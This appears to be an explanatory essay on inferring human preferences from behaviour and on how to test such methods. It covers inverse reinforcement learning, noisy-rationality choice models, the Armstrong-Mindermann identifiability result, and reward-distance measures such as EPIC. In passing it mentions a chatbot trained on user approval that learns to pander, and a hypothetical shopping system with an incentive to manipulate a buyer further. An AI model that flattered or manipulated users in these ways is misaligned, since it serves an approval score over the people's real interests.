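# Testing methods that infer human preferences on cases where people can judge the answer

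## How preferences are inferred, and what it takes to check the result

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, which of several options they pick, or which of two things they call better. Economists have done this for decades, mostly to predict how people will respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and newer, related work in machine learning. One of their examples is a study of car taxes in Denmark. The country has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was no record of how Danes behave under a low one. A team of economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to infer their preferences, then used those preferences to estimate the effects of a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax.

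Engineers began inferring preferences because they wanted machines to do jobs that nobody knows how to score with a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is harder to define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings. So engineers collect demonstrations or judgements from people and fit the formula to those.

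Economists and engineers cannot observe preferences directly. A camera can record someone drinking tea, but not how much they like it. Because an inferred preference can't be compared directly with the real one, testing the method requires cases where people know the right answer in some other way.

### Rewards, policies and regret

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, and an *action* is something the decision maker can do in it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* gives each situation or outcome a number for how good it is by someone's values. The probability of each next state after each action describes how the world responds, and a discount factor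 γ, between 0 and 1, represents the person's patience by making later rewards count for less.

Reward is not the same as value. The value of an action includes what the action leads to:

value of action a in state s = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

A commuter who walks to a bus stop in the rain gets little or no reward from the walk itself, but the walk has a high value because it helps the commuter get home.

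Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In chess the reward is easy to write down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs have used it to reach superhuman play. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Real people do not behave optimally, and the definition in Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) requires only an agent's policy or its observed behaviour. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

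Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, which call for different standards of success. One was to build an agent that behaves well in some domain, and any reward function that leads to good behaviour is enough for that. The other was to understand what a human or an animal wants, and a reward function that reproduces the behaviour may still be the wrong one.

The usual measure of how much a wrong answer matters is *regret*, the value someone loses, according to the true reward function, by acting on the inferred one.

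regret = (true value of the best policy) − (true value of the policy that looks best under the inferred reward)

Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1 for some person, and a machine serves whichever drink it scores higher. If the machine estimates the difference as 0.1, it is off by 0.9, but the person loses nothing because the machine still serves tea. If it estimates −0.1, the error is only slightly larger, but the machine serves coffee and the person loses 1 on every cup. Christiano and colleagues use the same measure without naming it. Where they know the true reward, they want their agent to earn nearly as much of it as an agent trained directly on that reward.

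### Choice models

To get from behaviour to reward, a method needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs lead to actions. Without one, a record of actions implies nothing about anyone's preferences. The commonest assumption is that people are noisily rational. They tend to pick better options, and the worse an option is, the less often they pick it:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / (sum of exp(β × value) over every available option)

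Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely to be chosen. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as every other option. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax or Boltzmann rationality.

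In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply the formula to demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off, which they treat as choosing "off" over letting the robot continue. To use the formula, the researcher has to decide which options the person was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues warn that in many cases nobody observes these options directly, and that a wrong list can make the inference wrong.

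The noise can be interpreted in different ways. In the economists' models, the person always picks what is best for them at that moment, and the choice looks random only because the observer doesn't know something relevant, such as that the person has a sore throat. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats the randomness as mistakes by the person. Both interpretations give the same probabilities for a single choice, but they differ on whether an out-of-character choice is evidence of what the person wants.

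When people compare just two things, researchers usually reach for the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisily rational formula with two options and β = 1. Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use a similar idea, based on the difference between two players' points. Christiano and colleagues used the rule to learn from people who watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which they preferred. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so that a single press of the wrong button wouldn't look like overwhelming evidence. With a difference of 10, the plain rule puts the chance of choosing the worse clip at about 1 in 22,000. With the adjustment, the chance never falls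 below 5%, however large the difference.

### Tea, coffee and a broken machine

Over four mornings, an office worker picks tea three times and coffee once. Suppose there are three hypotheses about her preferences: tea is better by 1, the two are equally good, or tea is worse by 1. The hypotheses start with equal probability, and β = 1. Under each hypothesis, the noisily rational formula gives the chance that she picks tea on any one morning. Multiplying the chances of her four choices gives the probability of the whole record under that hypothesis. Dividing each of the three results by their sum gives the updated probabilities of the hypotheses, known as posteriors.

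| Tea minus coffee | Chance of tea each morning | Chance of the four choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.105 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.34 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

So she probably likes tea better, but with only four mornings of evidence, there is still a fair chance that she doesn't care either way.

Now suppose the coffee machine was broken on the three mornings when she took tea. The record of her drinks and the arithmetic are the same, but the conclusion is wrong. Tea was the only drink available on those mornings, so she would have taken it under any of the three hypotheses, and the three teas are not evidence for any of them. Only the morning when she had a choice and took coffee is informative. Redoing the calculation with that morning alone gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49, and the hypothesis that was nearly ruled out is now the most probable.

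*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes the same mistake in a supermarket. A shopper picks a packet of peanuts, and a robot's software wrongly assumes that the shopper could see both an expensive packet in flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull one with extra peanuts. Some errors about the available options do more harm than others, and in the most extreme case the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

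### Why a good fit is not a check

We can't detect the mistake from the numbers alone, because two different accounts of what she wants fit her behaviour equally well. A reward difference of about 1.1 in favour of tea predicts that she drinks tea on 75% of mornings, which matches the record exactly. The record would be the same if she took coffee whenever she could and the coffee machine was down three days out of four.

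More data makes the original calculation more confident in the wrong answer. If the same pattern holds for a hundred mornings, with 75 teas and 25 coffees, the calculation puts the probability that tea is better above 0.99999. Testing its predictions on held-out mornings wouldn't reveal the error as long as the machine keeps breaking at the same rate, because the method would predict those choices well and still have the preference backwards.

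Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, in a post on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for the AI Alignment Forum, start from the premise that machine learning is good at predicting signals it can observe. Accuracy on those signals is much weaker evidence that a model has the right values for variables nobody observes. In preference inference, the unobserved variables are the preferences the method is meant to find.

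Rawat and Rust give a starker example, in which the reward for each action in each state is defined as the logarithm of the probability that a person chooses it. Putting this reward into the noisily rational formula reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly. The reward takes no insight to construct, and it is generally wrong because it mixes the reward of an action with the value of what comes after. For the commuter, it would score walking to the bus stop in the rain as pleasant in itself. Nobody would notice the error as long as the bus ran from that stop. But if the company moved the stop, a commuter following this reward would still walk to the old one, whereas the true reward would lead to the new one.

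Inferring preferences from behaviour depends on assumptions that the behaviour alone cannot confirm, and theorists have proved general versions of this. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that in both fields they survey, predictions about new conditions rest on assumptions that are hard to verify. They also note that such predictions have sometimes been accurate when the assumptions were roughly correct.

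### Cases with an answer people can check

A *human-checkable case* is a test case whose correct answer people can establish without relying on the method under test. Researchers score the inferred preference against this answer, called the *reference answer*. If someone instead checks the tea result by running a second program that also assumes a working coffee machine, the two will agree, but their agreement doesn't show that the result is correct.

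Checking an inferred preference also requires that the person has one, so it can't be done for someone who hasn't made up their mind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis from a conference of more than 100 participants, points out that even one person's preferences shift over time, depend on context and sometimes contradict each other. A preference that depends on context can still be checked if the test records that context, such as the weather for someone who wants tea on cold days and coffee on warm ones.

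People can come by a reference answer in four ways.

The experimenter can set the preference in advance. With a simulated person, this is as simple as writing a program that values coffee 1 unit more than the alternative, letting it choose for a while, and checking whether the method recovers the 1. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they replaced their human judges with a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. With real participants, the experimenter can pay more for one outcome than another. The right answer is then about as certain as it can be, but it applies to an artificial situation. A simulated person also has only the quirks that someone thought to program in, and it is easy to leave out something like a broken coffee machine.

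One way to check an inferred preference is to have people judge it. The office worker can say that she prefers coffee, or others can look at what a system did and decide whether it was what someone wanted. Christiano and colleagues use human judgement for tasks with no known reward function. They state the goal in ordinary language and have a person assess the behaviour against it, and they note that these are the tasks for which their method would be useful in practice. Human judgement comes close to testing directly whether the inference is right, but people make mistakes, and they can't judge behaviour that is too complicated for them to assess.

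A person's later choices can reveal what they prefer. In a study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers cited by Rawat and Rust, an IRL method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in data that wasn't used to fit it. These are real choices by people with something at stake, but they are still behaviour, which can reflect circumstances as well as preferences, as in the coffee machine example. A later choice is better evidence when conditions have changed in between. For example, what someone does the morning after the machine is repaired is more informative than what they do on another hundred mornings with it broken.

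Finally, facts can determine which answer a person should prefer. If someone wants the correct sum of a column of figures, arithmetic settles which of two answers they should prefer, however the answers are worded. Researchers use such cases to test reward models, the trained networks that score a language model's outputs as a stand-in for human preference. This method works only to the extent that the person cares about correctness, so it doesn't cover most of what people want from things like drinks, holidays or governments.

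### Testing a method and testing a result

Wherever the reference answer comes from, a test can evaluate either a method in general or a single inferred preference, and it is easy to confuse the two.

The tea example is small enough to test the method completely. We can simulate a drinker for whom tea is better by 1, with β = 1 and a working coffee machine, and repeat the four-morning calculation many times. The correct hypothesis is the most probable in 71% of runs. In 23%, the drinker chooses each drink twice, and "equally good" is the most probable. In the remaining 6%, the drinker happens to choose coffee at least three times, and the method wrongly infers that coffee is better. These error rates assume that the choice model is exactly right, and they would fall with more mornings.

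None of that shows whether the inference about this office worker is correct. She may be one of the 6%, or she may be nothing like the simulated drinker, in which case the 6% does not apply to her. To check, someone has to ask her, or fix the machine and see what she chooses. That settles her case but is almost no evidence that the method will be right about the next person, since a bad method will often be right about someone who likes tea.

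Software engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* credits the computer scientist Barry Boehm with the standard wording. In verification, engineers ask "Am I building the product right?" and in validation they ask "Am I building the right product?" *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applied the distinction to AI. Song and colleagues define verification as providing grounds for thinking that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society.

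The tea calculation passes verification because it updates three hypotheses under a noisily rational choice model, as specified, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the resulting probabilities of 0.58, 0.34 and 0.08. It fails validation because she actually wants coffee.

The same failure can affect later systems when preferences are inferred, because the inferred reward function becomes the specification for any system that acts on it. If that function wrongly ranks tea above coffee, engineers could prove that a drinks robot maximises it, and the robot would still bring tea to a coffee drinker every morning. Song and colleagues mention a more harmful case, in which a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. Such a chatbot may get a very high approval score, and the fault is in the choice of that score.

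When a simulated person follows exactly the choice model that the method assumes, recovering the planted reward is almost purely verification. It shows that the mathematics and the code do what their designers intended. Validation requires evidence that the model's designers did not create, such as a real person's report that the machine was broken.

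## Why behaviour alone cannot show that an inferred preference is right

The observer didn't know that the coffee machine was broken, but he could have found out by walking to the kitchen. Suppose he is missing no such facts. The machine works, he knows every option the office worker has, and he can predict what she will do in any situation, including ones that have never come up. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that he still wouldn't know what she wants.

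### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's foresight, bias and forgetfulness. In these terms, a choice model is a researcher's assumption about someone's planner. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R from it. Any pair that produces π is *compatible* with the behaviour. Since the observer can already predict every action, watching for longer will never eliminate a compatible pair.

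Suppose the office worker takes coffee every morning, with both drinks on offer. At least three pairs are compatible with that.

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What she takes | What a robot should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee | Coffee |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee | Tea |
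| Indifferent: takes coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee | Either |

More varied data won't show which of the three versions is right. Suppose the observer discovers that she switches to tea when the coffee is cold. The rational version then gives cold coffee a reward of −1, the anti-rational version gives it +1, and the indifferent version has her take tea on those mornings for no reason.

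Modelling choices as noisy doesn't separate them either, because β and the reward appear only as a product in the noisily rational formula. A preference for coffee with β = −1 predicts exactly the same choices as an equally strong preference for tea with β = 1. Researchers normally rule out negative values of β, but they do so before they look at any data.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This can be proved with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It limits the planner only slightly, since the planner must be able to produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

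An agent that acts without knowing which reward function is right can do badly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that, whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. If rewards range from −1 to 1, a drinks machine's worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when it serves a drink worth −1 instead of one worth 1. A machine with no information about the person's preferences can choose by coin flip, which reduces its expected regret in the worst case to 1, the lowest it can achieve.

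We reject the idea that the office worker takes the drink she likes less, but our reason for rejecting it isn't in the record of her drinks. Sometimes both explanations of a person's behaviour are ordinary human motives. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a full house and loses only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting as if he does, and she calls. If she wants money, calling makes sense because the odds are on her side. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, calling also makes sense. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An observer could tell them apart by watching what she does when she knows his cards, but only by assuming that she acts to get what she wants.

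### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually follow Occam's razor and take the simplest. "She likes coffee and takes what she likes" sounds simpler than "she likes tea and always takes what she likes less". Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether the first kind of explanation is still simpler when simplicity is defined precisely. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

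Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program that describes a compatible pair into a program for the person's behaviour. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent pair is close to this limit, because it consists of a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is, and a reward of zero.

Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour is a million characters long, and each of these small additions takes at most 100 characters. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 characters, since a shorter one would give a shorter program for the behaviour. The indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same argument to a pair in which every action the person takes has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the planner chooses the action with the highest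 immediate reward. This reward closely resembles the one Rawat and Rust built from the logarithm of choice probabilities, and both only restate the person's behaviour.

The anti-rational explanation is even harder to rule out. Flipping the sign of the reward and reversing the planner in the true pair gives another pair that fits the behaviour and takes at most a few more characters to write. For example, "pick the higher: coffee 1, tea 0" and "pick the lower: coffee 0, tea 1" both describe a person who chooses coffee, but in the second the person prefers tea. The second is one letter shorter, even though it is wrong for someone who prefers coffee.

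These results require a reasonable programming language, in which steps like flipping a sign are short to write. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair, but they would have to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that penalise slow programs, and found that the problem remains. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the empty pairs above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to allow other pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

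Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the empty ones because it contains a lot of extra information about the person's mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to include how strong this effect is for that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The empty pairs don't need this information, because they treat nothing the person does as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have been trying to define human rationality for thousands of years, and that if there were a short procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, someone would probably have found it.

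This part of the argument is open to doubt. If a brain really does produce behaviour by combining desires with biased planning, the shortest program for the behaviour might do the same, and the true pair would then be no more complex than necessary. Physicists face a similar difficulty in principle, since they could "explain" the history of the universe with initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing, yet preferring simple theories seems to work well for them. But physicists mostly want to predict what happens, or what would happen if they changed something. The observer in the theorem can already do that for the office worker, and still has to decide which of her actions were mistakes. And even if the true pair is among the simplest, its negative is too.

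### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could deduce from observation alone. People evidently have such assumptions. We constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and we often agree, for example that someone who trips on a kerb didn't want to fall.

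Economists have relied on a strong assumption of this kind in the theory of revealed preference, which treats people's choices as rational and infers their preferences from those choices. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approximation is often acceptable but can go too far, since someone who fails at something achievable did not necessarily want to fail. They also consider noisy rationality too strong, because it treats mistakes as random when many are systematic. A preference for simplicity alone is too weak. They hope that an assumption of intermediate strength, combined with data, will be enough to identify people's preferences.

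In the drinks example, we need only assume that she is more likely to take a drink she likes than one she dislikes. That eliminates two rows of the table. Other cases need a more contentious assumption. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing manipulative advertisements for it. She may now want the product, or the advertisements may have overridden what she wants. Both explanations predict the purchase. A shopping system built on the first explanation would have an incentive to manipulate her further, because it would count every resulting purchase as a satisfied preference.

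### An older ambiguity that often does no harm

Researchers already knew of another reason why behaviour doesn't determine a reward function, which is easy to confuse with Armstrong and Mindermann's. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and there are typically many. Mario Martin notes in lecture slides on their method that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, since all behaviour then earns the same reward. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

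This ambiguity exists even when the observer knows the planner. If a perfectly rational person always chooses coffee over tea, she may like it slightly more or enormously more. The difference doesn't affect which of the two drinks a robot should bring her, but it does affect whether the robot should walk ten minutes in the rain to get her coffee.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a general test. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data of some kind would reveal about a reward function R, and let g(R) be what someone wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

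f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

By this test, most of the kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues studied are good enough for finding an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are an exception. If someone reliably ranks an apple above a pear and a pear above a plum, nobody can tell from those rankings whether she would swap the pear for a coin flip between the apple and the plum. A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, mistakes are rarer when the difference in reward is larger, so we can infer the strength of a preference from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the mistakes following exactly that rule, and on having unlimited data.

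Some ambiguity is harmless in every environment. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and someone changes a commuter's reward function by adding 9 for arriving at the bus stop and subtracting 10 for leaving it one step later. At the moment of arrival, the later penalty is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel and the best policy stays the same. This kind of change, called *potential shaping*, can make an inferred reward look strange, as if the commuter enjoyed standing at bus stops, without misleading anyone who uses it to choose actions.

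An inferred preference that fits past behaviour but is wrong becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a bus is on time half the time, and a commuter gets a reward of 2 when it's on time and 0 when it's late. The bus is worth 1 to her on average and cycling is worth 1.5, so she cycles. A second commuter values cycling the same but gets 0 when the bus is on time and 2 when it's late. The bus is worth 1 to her too, so she also cycles, and an observer can't tell from their behaviour which preference each one has. If the service improves so that 90% of buses run on time, the bus becomes worth 1.8 to the first commuter, who should switch to it, and 0.2 to the second, who should keep cycling.

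Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the reward can depend on how an action turns out, and the data determine only its average over outcomes, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. Collecting data from several environments addresses this. Watching the commuter under both timetables would show which rewards she has, provided the observer knows how she makes decisions. It would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an anti-rational commuter with all her rewards negated would behave identically under every timetable.

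### Alice, the dull job and Bob

In practice, researchers get around the theorem by fixing a choice model in advance, but that model may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a choice model with no errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Small errors can be tolerable, but Steinhardt and Evans give examples of intolerable ones in their post on IRL.

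Alice has nine days to write a paper, which she finds tedious. Working gives her a utility of −1 on the day she does it, each day of delay carries a tiny penalty, and finishing brings a reward whose size the observer wants to infer. A fully rational Alice would either write the paper on day 1 or never write it. Alice instead puts it off until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with a noisily rational choice model. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to Alice than the trouble of writing it. When she finally wrote it, the estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because the most plausible explanation under this model was that Alice behaves very randomly.

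They also tried a choice model that allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In a simple version, an outcome d days away, good or bad, counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Suppose doing the work has a value of −1 to Alice, and finishing it brings a benefit of 7 five days later. Today, she values working now at −1 + 7/6 ≈ 0.17 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 7/7 = 0.5, so she puts it off. The next day the values are the same, so she puts it off again. On the last day, her only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so she works. When the model allowed for this pattern, they never confidently inferred that Alice didn't care.

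A better choice model corrects the inference about Alice, but only if someone thinks to include it. Psychologists have documented many other ways people depart from rationality, and any of them could matter for the next person. The data also don't show whether the delay was a mistake. Steinhardt and Evans treat it as one, but a person who sincerely enjoyed eight days off and then a rush would produce the same data.

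In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring job for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A theory that she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A theory that accounts for her goal could get 100%, but if it's slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and misses two days, it scores lower, at 98%. The longer the plan, the smaller the advantage of accounting for the goal. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a precedent from language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a chain of words had predicted the next word better than models based on grammatical structure, even though linguists were confident that the structure is real.

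The difference would show if a short cut to the goal became available, because the theory that she enjoys the work predicts that she'll ignore it. Accuracy averaged over all her actions is therefore a poor test. A much better one is accuracy on the few actions that depend most on what she wants, and Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on those predictions. But someone must already have some idea of what her goal might be to pick them out.

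Bob is a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or he may think that he'd go back to it whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts what he would do across a wide range of hypothetical situations, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with data from an endless series of them. They think an AI system that assists Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and that not offering them isn't paternalism, because he may not value smoking.

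It may well be more accurate to say that Bob wants to smoke and also wishes he didn't, and that neither wish is the real Bob. That doesn't make his preferences easier to infer from his behaviour, because someone still has to decide which wish an assistant should serve. A common suggestion is that we could learn people's values just by predicting what they choose after they've had time to think, consult experts or try out the options. This relies on the normative assumption that reflection brings people closer to their values, though that assumption is fairly attractive.

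### Why perfect prediction isn't enough

Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* simplifies the problem further by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers it wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who also knows everything about the person's behaviour, is in essentially the same position.

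His argument depends on what people want to use an inferred preference for. A system can match an expert by copying them, and a more accurate model of the expert makes a better copy. To do better than the expert, the system must know which of the expert's actions to leave out. A perfect model of a weak chess player reproduces every blunder. To be useful to that player, it needs a separate judgement that winning was the aim and losing the queen was an error, and predicting the blunders more accurately doesn't provide that judgement. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which describes how a person's actions depart from their aims, "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

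In chess the judgement is easy because everyone knows the aim. Christiano accepts that simple models of error also work well enough in other narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Engineers also can't train a model of human error in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions, because a model can predict a decision accurately without separating the good part from the bad part. He also allows that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what the human brain is optimising was never well defined. If there is a principled answer, he thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue for them.

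### What a human judgement adds

The obvious solution is to ask the office worker which drink she likes. If she says coffee, that seems to rule out the theory that she likes tea and always takes the wrong drink. Likewise, Alice could have told the observer on day 6 that she cared about her paper. Human judgements seem to provide information that the record of behaviour lacks about which actions were mistakes.

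But what the office worker says when someone asks her about coffee is also behaviour. It is part of her complete policy, so the theorem applies to it too. An anti-rational tea drinker, who reliably acts against her own interests, would say "coffee" and get the wrong drink again. To take her answer at face value, the observer has to assume a choice model in which people understand the question, know what they like and tell the truth.

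That model can be wrong too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. In another study, participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So Armstrong and Mindermann reject simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality. If Bob is in denial, his assessment might be the least reliable.

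The objection is logically correct. No test can free preference inference from assumptions, because the theorem covers any evidence that consists of what people do or say. But the objection applies equally to every method, including those that never consult anyone. In those methods, the assumption is implicit in the choice model and covers everything the person does. A human-checked case replaces it with a narrow claim, such as "Alice wants to finish this paper". Alice, her supervisor or her friends can dispute that claim, whereas hardly any of them could say whether her choices follow a noisily rational distribution with β = 1.

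The check also relies on a different assumption from the method's. The inference about Alice assumed that her daily actions reflect her priorities. Believing her answer requires only that she can report, when asked, whether she cares about something. Suppose an inference between two options is right 80% of the time, people's answers to such questions are right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and neither option is more likely to begin with. When the two agree, the chance that they're right is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.01), or nearly 99%. When they disagree, one of them is wrong, and researchers have a specific case to investigate. If the errors aren't independent, agreement is weaker evidence. For example, an observer who asks Bob's fellow smokers whether Bob really values smoking may get the same denial from several people.

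Inspecting how someone reaches a decision could provide another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for their poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's high, and the other estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls if it's low. Both programs produce the same action, but anyone who reads the code can see whether she is trying to win or lose. This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents it. For a human player, someone would have to find the corresponding quantity in her brain without a label to identify it.

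A single reliable judgement is enough to expose an inference that has all of someone's preferences backwards, but not one that has only some of them backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an explanation can use one planner and reward for some situations and a different pair for the rest. The office worker might be rational about drinks and anti-rational about pensions. Checking a hundred of her drink choices would not reveal this. To conclude anything about her pension from those choices, the observer has to assume that she makes both kinds of decision in a similar way.

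## Experiments in which the true preference is set in advance

The experimenter chooses a reward function in advance, so there is no need to ask people afterwards what they wanted. The experimenter then produces behaviour from that function, gives only the behaviour to the inference method, and compares the inferred reward function with the original. In a simulated agent, the chosen reward is called a *planted reward*. With real participants, it is called an *induced value*, and experimenters usually create it by paying participants for certain outcomes.

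These experiments are most informative when a method fails. If a method can't recover a preference for coffee from a program written to prefer coffee, there is little reason to trust it to infer an office worker's preferences. If it succeeds, we learn only that it works on people who behave like the program.

### Two ways to score a recovered reward

Experimenters can score the answer by regret. They train an agent on the recovered reward, let it act, and add up how much true reward it earns. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can mislead, because the agent may do badly when the recovered reward is right but training failed, and may do well even when the recovered reward is wrong.

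Suppose someone likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and a method infers the order coffee, water, tea. A drinks machine using the inferred reward serves coffee every time, so its regret is zero. If the coffee runs out, it serves water, the drink the person likes least.

The alternative is to compare the two reward functions directly, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that two reward functions can be far apart numerically and rank every policy the same way, or be almost identical and rank them in opposite ways. For example, a function that scores coffee 1 point above tea always leads to the same drink as one that scores it 100 points above, but a function that scores coffee 0.01 points above tea never leads to the same drink as one that scores tea 0.01 points above coffee.

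Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. It starts by rewriting each reward function in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, so the terms in square brackets are averages. They cancel any potential shaping, such as the bonus for arriving at a bus stop and the matching penalty for leaving it. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

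D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the drinks example, let the true rewards for coffee, tea and water be 2, 1 and 0, and the inferred ones 2, 0 and 1. Here, converting each reward function to standard form just means subtracting its average from each reward. The correlation and the distance are then both 0.5. The distance therefore shows that the inferred rewards put tea and water in the wrong order, which regret does not show when coffee is available.

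### Why the two scores can disagree

Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for an agent on a three-by-three grid. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both have the same best route, so a regret test could wrongly treat them as equivalent. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 rather than zero. If the floor is slippery, the best route under Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4.

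The distance can also be small when the regret is large. The correlation has to be computed over some collection of possible moves, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and errors on moves outside it don't count. To demonstrate this, they built a reward function called Mirage for a maze in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

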